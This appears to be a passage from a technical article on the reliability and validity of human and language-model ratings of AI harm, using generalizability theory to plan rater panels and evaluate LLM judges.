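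The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. This would be worrying if it held generally, because safety labels would be least dependable where mistakes do the most harm. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers had ten types of risk to choose from to compare.

Three people can't represent psychiatry, and because each rated every response only once, we can't separate settled opinions from noise. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people can find good reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Still, the interviews give a reason for the disagreement over boundaries, which no coefficient could do. Other clinicians can recognize and assess that reason, so it is fairly good evidence of a real difference in standards. The evidence for such a difference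 is weaker for the other seven qualities.

### Asking raters to draw on their own experience

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether the labelling procedure affects how much people disagree. They asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point harm scale. Before rating, 60 of them read a short scenario and discussed their own experience of the topic with a language model. The model turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

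Krippendorff's alpha was 0.111 without the preparation and 0.066 with it. The average harm rating was higher with preparation, at 3.1 instead of 2.8. Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the five categories, was 2.05 bits with preparation and 1.88 without, out of a possible 2.32. (Entropy tends to come out lower in smaller groups, but the difference in group sizes explains only about 0.02 bits of the gap.)

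The effect seemed to vary by topic. On posts about religion, prepared raters gave higher scores than the others, but their scores were about as spread out, which looks like a general increase in severity. On posts about gender, prepared raters' average score hardly differed but their scores were more spread out, so the preparation seems to have moved people in opposite directions. Each comparison uses at most ten posts.

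Carelessness would also lower agreement, but the prepared raters didn't write shorter explanations or spend less time per post. In a sample of 24 participants, 51% of the explanations from prepared raters drew on their own experience, identity or familiarity with the kind of rhetoric in the post, compared with 21% from the others. The lower agreement is therefore more likely to come from personal judgment than from carelessness.

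It is less clear whether the preparation revealed opinions people already held or created new ones. The language model chose which parts of their experience to ask about and wrote the story they reread. The researchers could find out more by asking the same people to rate the posts again weeks later without the story.

The fall in alpha is also small, and the paper gives no interval for it. Munir and colleagues wrote posts that people from different backgrounds were meant to read differently, so low agreement was expected in both groups. They describe their effect sizes as an upper bound.

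### Disagreement that isn't a difference of opinion

Raters can disagree because they hold different legitimate views, but also because they are careless, have misunderstood the instructions or lack context. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that rating a response meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. If the ratings converged when raters were given a short description of the user, missing context caused the disagreement.

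*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks for such causes in DICES. The researchers built an "annotator policy model" for each rater, a short list of rules that predicts which conversations the person will call unsafe. The rules refer to features such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. Comparing these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels revealed three patterns:

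- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics.

The paper attributes the first pattern to a misunderstanding of the task, which calls for clearer instructions, and the other two to gaps in the policy, which call for a more specific policy. But a rater who marks a friendly reply to racist abuse as unsafe may have judged the abuse instead of the reply, or may think that a friendly reply condones the abuse. Developers could find out which by asking the rater, or by showing the same reply after a harmless message.

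The same models suggest that majority voting hides some groups' concerns. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot warmly changed the subject. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call this conversation unsafe.

These rules are best used as leads to follow up. The researchers tested the rules' accuracy mainly on labels from language models, and designed the rules so that a feature can only raise the predicted chance that a conversation is unsafe. The rules therefore can't represent a rater who excuses a reply because of its context.

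Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether carelessness explained disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts where raters were split between "hateful" and "offensive", pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words (an average overlap of 0.59), as did pairs who chose the same label (0.57). Many raters therefore seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they made the post hateful or offensive.

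This doesn't rule out carelessness, because almost anyone would highlight the slur in a short post that contains one. The test also leaves out the 57% of contested posts that at least one rater called normal. Merging "hateful" and "offensive" would reduce the share of contested posts from about half to under 30%, but only because the question would be less precise.

### One policy or many views

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and Pierrehumbert distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written policy. They consider both legitimate but want dataset creators to choose one explicitly. If the instructions are vague, some raters will follow their own view and others will guess at a policy, which makes their disagreements hard to interpret.

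Prescriptive annotation promotes fairness, since identical posts get the same treatment only if raters apply one standard. Critics can also read and challenge a written policy, but not the unstated standards of whoever the developer happened to hire. A policy can protect a minority from the majority's impressions, as Hou's does for speakers of African American English. When the goal is to apply one standard, high agreement is desirable, and disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the policy.

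Perspectivism is the view that different people can legitimately give different labels to the same item, so a dataset should preserve the distribution of their views. One argument for it is that researchers can reduce a distribution to a single label later but can't recover it from that label. Single labels can also make a classifier too confident. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on majority labels, and its average confidence was 71% when it was wrong about posts that had split raters between "hateful" and "offensive". Training on the raters' full distribution lowered this to 65% but did not significantly improve accuracy.

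But a distribution of ratings also describes only the people who took part, and it includes their mistakes. A filter still has to block a post or let it through. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. They may be right, but a developer who keeps the ratings separate must still choose what the chatbot should do.

A developer can combine the two approaches by collecting people's own views to help write a policy, then training raters to apply it. The ratings should preserve disagreement in the first step and contain little of it in the second.

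### Validity for a particular use

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. On this account, a harm label can't be valid in general. Messick described two main threats to validity, and perfect agreement is compatible with both:

- *The measure leaves out something important.* A written policy that doesn't mention lynching is an example.
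- *The measure includes something irrelevant.* If all the raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, posts in that dialect will consistently score higher. The item component will then grow, and the labels will look more reliable.

Michael Kane, another measurement researcher, proposed setting out each step of the argument that leads from a score to a decision. For a harm filter, the steps might be:

1. The rater's answer reflects the judgment the developer asked for.
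2. Other suitable raters would give a similar answer.
3. The answer reflects how the conversation would affect the people who see it.
4. Blocking the conversation is the right response.

Agreement is direct evidence only for the second step. It gives some support to the first, since raters who misunderstood the task in different ways would be unlikely to agree, but it provides little evidence about the other two.

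The labels of DIVE's trained raters can therefore be good evidence of whether an image breaks the policy but poor evidence of whether the public would find it biased. Claims about whole AI systems need further support. In Gringras's analysis, about 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on some safety benchmarks and badly on others. Even if raters agreed perfectly about every answer, the combined score wouldn't show that one model is generally safer than another.

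### A sequence of checks

A developer with a high agreement figure can check what it means in this order:

1. Write down what the labels are for and whose judgment they should represent.
2. Find out how the items were chosen and how common each label is. Calculate agreement separately for borderline items and for the rarer label.
3. Put excluded raters back and recalculate. Leave out only those who failed a check that doesn't depend on their opinion about harm.
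4. Estimate the variance components with groups in the model. If all the raters come from one group, have another group rate some of the items.
5. Repeat some of the ratings to separate settled opinions from noise.
6. Read the items with the most disagreement and ask raters for their reasons. Clarify the instructions, add missing context and have new raters try again.
7. Show some of the items with high agreement to people outside the panel, especially people the content is about.

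If raters still disagree after the instructions are made clearer, and the same raters give the same ratings again later, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in judgment. Statistics can describe that difference but can't determine what to do about it.

Suppose a filter blocks any conversation that scores 7 or more. In the invented table, group A gives conversation P1 an average of 5 and group B gives it 9. If the groups count equally, the score is 7 and the filter blocks P1. If they count in proportion to their size and A makes up 90% of users, the score is 5.4 and the filter allows P1. If B's view takes priority because the conversation is about B, the filter blocks P1.

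More ratings would make the 5 and the 9 more precise, but they wouldn't show which of these rules to use. That depends on how we weigh the harm to B of seeing the conversation against the harm to A of losing it.

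## Choosing raters and items, including language models as raters

Once a G-study has supplied the variance components, a developer can work out how dependable a labelling plan would be before paying for it. Suppose every rater judges every item, and raters are nested in random groups. The coefficient for ranking items is then:

*generalizability coefficient = item variance ÷ (item variance + item-by-group variance ÷ G + residual variance ÷ (G × R))*

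G is the number of groups and R is the number of raters in each. For the dependability coefficient, the error also includes the group variance divided by G and the rater variance divided by G × R.

With the components from the invented table, eight raters in two groups of four give 2.00 ÷ (2.00 + 0.67 + 0.33) = 0.67. Eight raters in four groups of two give 2.00 ÷ (2.00 + 0.33 + 0.33) = 0.75. The residual contributes the same error in both plans, but doubling the number of groups halves the error from item-by-group differences.

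| Eight raters | Ranking items for people in general | Comparing items with a threshold | Ranking items for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of four | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Four groups of two | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Eight groups of one | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

(The simulated teams of DICES raters varied in size and diversity together, so they couldn't show this effect on its own.)

### Groups, raters, items or repeats

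Additional raters can't fully make up for missing groups. These are the smallest panels that reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 with the invented components:

| Groups | Raters per group | Total raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | – |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

If the item-by-group variance were zero, the split between groups wouldn't affect the ranking at all, and a developer could hire whoever was available.

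Adding a group often costs money beyond what its raters are paid, such as for translating the instructions or finding a local recruiter. The best number of raters per group is then √[(cost of adding a group ÷ cost of adding a rater) × (residual variance ÷ item-by-group variance)]. The variance ratio is 2 in the invented table, so if adding a group costs eight times as much as adding a rater, the developer should hire four people from each group and use the rest of the budget to add groups.

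Having the same person rate an item again reduces only the noise. In the worked example, noise made up 0.67 of the 2.67 residual, and stable personal judgment made up the other 2.00. Two groups of two raters who each judge every item twice would reach 0.62, compared with 0.67 for two groups of four who judge every item once. A repeat rating would be the better purchase only if a new person's first rating cost more than seven times as much. Developers should still pay for some repeats in the G-study to estimate the noise.

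Adding items is worthwhile when the result is an average over items, such as a chatbot's safety score or the typical gap between two groups. It does not improve the labels of items already in the dataset.

All these predictions are only as good as the components behind them, so a real plan needs far more data than the invented table.

### Scores for each group

The best plan changes if the developer wants to know what each group thinks. Group B's particular reactions to an item are then part of the score:

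*coefficient for one group = (item variance + item-by-group variance) ÷ (item variance + item-by-group variance + residual variance ÷ R)*

Only the number of raters in that group matters. Two groups of four raters now do better than four groups of two (0.83 compared with 0.71). Reaching 0.80 takes four raters per group, or five when comparing a group's score with a threshold.

Finding the items on which A and B differ by an unusual amount takes even more raters, because each gap is the difference between two noisy averages. With these components and R raters from each group, the gap's coefficient is R ÷ (R + 2), so a developer would need eight raters from each group to reach 0.80.

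Random recruitment rarely provides enough people from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel needs 80 people to include four of its members on average. Recruiting equal numbers from every group is cheaper, and a developer who needs an overall average can then weight each group by its share of the population.

### How many ratings are enough to compare two models

Developers also use human ratings to test whether one AI model predicts people's judgments better than another. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated this comparison using three real datasets. They drew a sample of human ratings as the reference, then drew further ratings of the same items to stand in for model A's answers. They produced model B's answers the same way but changed 10 to 40% of them at random,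 so a good test should show that A is better.

They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 100 ratings per item, and simulated each combination 1,000 times. The table gives the smallest budget that distinguished A from B at p < 0.05, written as items × ratings per item. "Majority label" means the test scored each model on whether it matched the most common answer. "Label shares" means the test compared the whole distribution of answers.

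| Data and sampling | 30% changed, majority label | 30% changed, label shares | 20% changed, majority label | 20% changed, label shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, same raters for every item | 125 × 40 | 10 × 100 | Over 50,000 ratings | 25 × 100 |
| D3, raters drawn separately for each item | 100 × 100 | 10 × 100 | 250 × 100 | 25 × 100 |
| Toxicity (social media comments), same raters within each batch | 2,500 × 1 | 50 × 20 | 5,000 × 1 | 250 × 10 |

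There is no single best number of ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators consider collecting more than the usual three to five, and using measures that compare the share of ratings each label receives. In earlier work, they found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, with more than ten per item, but they treated one person's ratings of different items as independent.

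That assumption makes results look more certain than they are. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value for the majority label was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In the Toxicity data, keeping raters together in batches raised the required budget from 500 to 2,500. (The study tried only certain budgets, so the real increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.)

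When the same panel rates every item, its severity doesn't average out as items are added. This crossed design is good for a G-study but inefficient for estimating an average over many items. For that, it is better to spread the ratings over more people, with enough items in common to compare the raters.

The small numbers of items in the table may not be enough for a real model. Model B's errors fell at random on every item, so any ten conversations would reveal them equally well. A real model might do well on most topics but badly on self-harm, and ten conversations could easily miss this. The table also gives the split with the lowest p-value at each budget, so 100 ratings per item may be more than necessary.

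### AI systems as the object of measurement

When a benchmark compares chatbots that all face the same items and raters, the difficulty of the items and the severity of the raters cancel out. What remains is:

*error variance = system-by-item ÷ I + system-by-rater ÷ R + (system-by-item-by-rater + noise) ÷ (I × R)*

I is the number of items and R is the number of raters. System-by-rater variance arises when raters differ about which chatbots are better. Adding items can't reduce it, because it isn't divided by I. With one rater and unlimited items, the coefficient can't exceed system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-rater variance). If raters belong to groups, there is also a system-by-group term that only more groups can reduce. A chatbot whose jokes offend mainly one group would add to this term.

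*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated this ceiling for language-model judges. It covered 14 models released between 2024 and 2026, each with three prompt configurations, for a total of 42 systems. Nine judge models each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The benchmarks measure the general quality of answers rather than harm.

| Benchmark | Ceiling for one judge, all nine judges | Ceiling for one judge, six current judges | Current judges needed for 0.80 with 30 items |
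|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |

To see how much the choice of judges mattered, the study included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate in the full set of nine. The ceiling therefore depends on which judges are used as well as on the benchmark.

The scoring procedure mattered as much. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised its ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test of 11 systems. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so a developer needs to show each pair in both orders.

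These figures also depend on how different the systems are. The proportion of variance due to systems on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8% when the study kept only the ten newest models. With 30 items and one judge, the benchmark couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.63 points. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that the study found were smaller than that.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that most comparisons of models by human preference involve small differences, which take far more judgments to detect than researchers usually collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means that the study was too small, not that the models are equally good. Differences were easier to detect on curated benchmarks with less variation between prompts, but results from such benchmarks apply to a narrower range of prompts.

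Gringras asked whether a single safety score could rank AI models across benchmarks and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that, for example, splits a task among several copies of it. Gringras tested February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The coefficient of 0.25 (interval 0 to 0.88) is based on five models because one lacked usable sycophancy results.

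Because the models' relative safety varied so much between benchmarks, Gringras predicts that even eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient only to 0.51. If that projection is extended, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 50 benchmarks. Having more raters judge the existing answers would barely raise the coefficient.

But five models are too few to show that models have no general level of safety. The interval includes values that would make the score useless and values that would make it good. The estimate was 0.37 with all six models and a method that allows for missing data, and 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark.

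### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are cheap and fast. Messing examined such ratings for 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The responses came from four systems released in the second half of 2025: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three other components accompany the 43.8% due to the choice among three judges:

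- Differences between responses within a hazard category account for 20.8%.
- Item-by-judge differences account for 16.7%.
- Prompt wording accounts for under 0.5% by itself, but judges' different reactions to the wording account for 12.4%.

These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, not in a single rating. Messing's formula divides the judge variance by 3, the number of judges, and the item-by-judge variance by 423, the number of judges times the number of responses. Reversing these divisions gives 43.8 × 3 = 131 for judge variance and 16.7 × 423 = 7,064 for item-by-judge variance. In a single rating, item-by-judge variance is therefore over 50 times as large as judge variance.

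Differences in judges' severity therefore matter most to a developer who wants an overall safety score, while disagreements over particular responses matter to one who wants each response labeled correctly. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline responses, such as refusals that might not have been adequate.

Messing's D-study predicts that replacing one judge and one prompt with three of each would cut the standard error of the overall score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

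*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) obtains overall scores more cheaply by assigning judges in rotation, so that each one scores the same number of answers and their differences in severity cancel out. In a test on MT-Bench, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as both contestants and judges. With five judge calls per question under either method, relying on a single judge changed the top-ranked model in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 20% for rotation.

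Rotation doesn't suit labels for individual items, though, because differences in severity cancel in the average but remain in each label.

### Shared bias and repeated calls

Language models can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose real differences in harm between conversations have a variance of 2, an error shared by all models has a variance of 1, and each model's own error has a variance of 2. The shared error varies across conversations but not across models, so the estimated item variance includes it. Four models then have a generalizability coefficient of 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5) = 0.86, although their average rating correlates with real harm at only 0.76. As the number of models grows, the coefficient approaches 1, but the correlation never exceeds 0.82.

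If all the models are too lenient by the same amount on every conversation, the bias lowers the grand mean but doesn't change any variance component. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which corrects each judge toward the panel's average but can't be used to check whether that average is right.

Consistency statistics can miss a large bias in a single model too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, check invented science answers for specific claims. The model marked 10.4% of absent claims as present and 0.1% of present claims as absent. Yet a common measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for perfectly correct ones. Only comparing the verdicts with known answers revealed the leniency. For harm, the nearest equivalent is to compare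 the models with people outside the panel, who may disagree among themselves.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* found a similar limit with SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation between the judges' and experts' orderings of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last few increases in size didn't improve it.

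Calling one model repeatedly provides even less independent information. A thousand calls are like one person rating an item a thousand times without remembering earlier answers. They average out that model's noise but don't sample differences between people or groups. Using different providers doesn't help much either, since the same study found that switching providers for one model produced only 1 to 5% as much disagreement as switching between models.

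Using models from different developers gives more varied ratings. Among five models with downloadable weights, those from different families disagreed roughly twice as much as those from the same family. But differences between model families don't correspond to differences between Black and White Americans, or between people in India and the United States.

(Developers should also check that repeated calls are really new. In this study, the software at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.)

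### Predicting what human groups think

A developer could instead ask a model to predict how a particular group would rate each item. In an early test on the crossed part of DICES, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found that GPT-4's yes/no ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average of 112 human raters, compared with 0.51 for the median rater.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's rating is a noisy estimate of a large panel's average. If one person's ratings typically correlate with the panel's average at 0.51, the average of two people's ratings would correlate with it at about 0.64. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual differences between White raters and Black, Asian or Latino raters. These differences are hard for any model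 to predict because they come from small groups.

In a newer test, Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether a majority of raters in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. They trained DeBERTa-Large (2021) and Gemma-3-4B (2025) on ratings from DICES, CREHate and D3. They also prompted two small reasoning models from 2025, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

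They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. On DICES and CREHate, the models did better than a baseline that always answers "unsafe". They did not consistently do better on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. There, every model did about as well as the baseline or worse for two quadrants: countries with secular, survival values and countries with traditional, self-expression values.

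Larger models released since then may do better, so these results don't show that the task is impossible. The labels may also account for part of the difficulty, since a handful of raters often determines a quadrant's majority.

The trained models were more useful for finding contested items. Saakyan and colleagues mixed the 485 D3 items that their rule flagged as culturally sensitive with 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma told the two sets apart with an F1 of 0.72, and DeBERTa with 0.71. Calling every item sensitive would have scored 0.67, so the improvement is modest.

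Contested items are much rarer in practice than in this balanced test. If Gemma found 72% of them and wrongly picked 28% of the rest, about a quarter of its picks would be contested in a dataset where 11% of items are. That is over twice the rate from choosing at random. The real figure could be lower, because training on this task also taught the models to pick out items that everyone considers unsafe. Some of the flagged items may also reflect chance or differences in severity, as the earlier analysis of D3 suggested.

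### Comparing human and model raters directly

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* put human and model raters in the same crossed design. Two trained examiners and seven language models scored 120 Chinese essays by 30 American college students. The models included GPT-3.5, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini. Scoring began in October 2023 and took about 18 months.

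Each student wrote two stories and two email replies. With two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models, although the models differed less in severity. The gap came mainly from the variance component that combines noise with raters' reactions to a particular student's essay on a particular topic. For stories, this component was 0.31 for the models and 0.07 for the examiners. An agreement measure based only on average scores would not have shown this difference.

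Mixed panels did better than panels of models alone. One examiner and two models had a higher coefficient than three models. For emails, however, one examiner and one model did better than one examiner and two models. Adding the second model raised the models' share of the average from half to two thirds, which gave the less reliable raters more weight. A developer can avoid this by weighting raters by their reliability instead of equally.

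The comparison has only two examiners, who shared professional training. It also treats seven models of very different ability as a random sample, while a developer would normally choose the best ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reached the opposite result on SummEval with more recent models. Disagreement about which systems were better, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for the models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The studies also differ in task and object of measurement, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the reversal. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) partly addresses this by including pairs of versions of the same model in a crossed essay-scoring design with repeated runs.

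Neither comparison is about harm. If models are more consistent than people, that helps when they apply a written policy but can mislead when the score is supposed to represent the public.

A developer with a limited budget can combine human and model raters by having a trained model pick out items that are likely to divide people and paying human panels from several groups to rate them. The panels should also rate a random sample of the remaining items, because otherwise no person would see the divisive items that the model missed.
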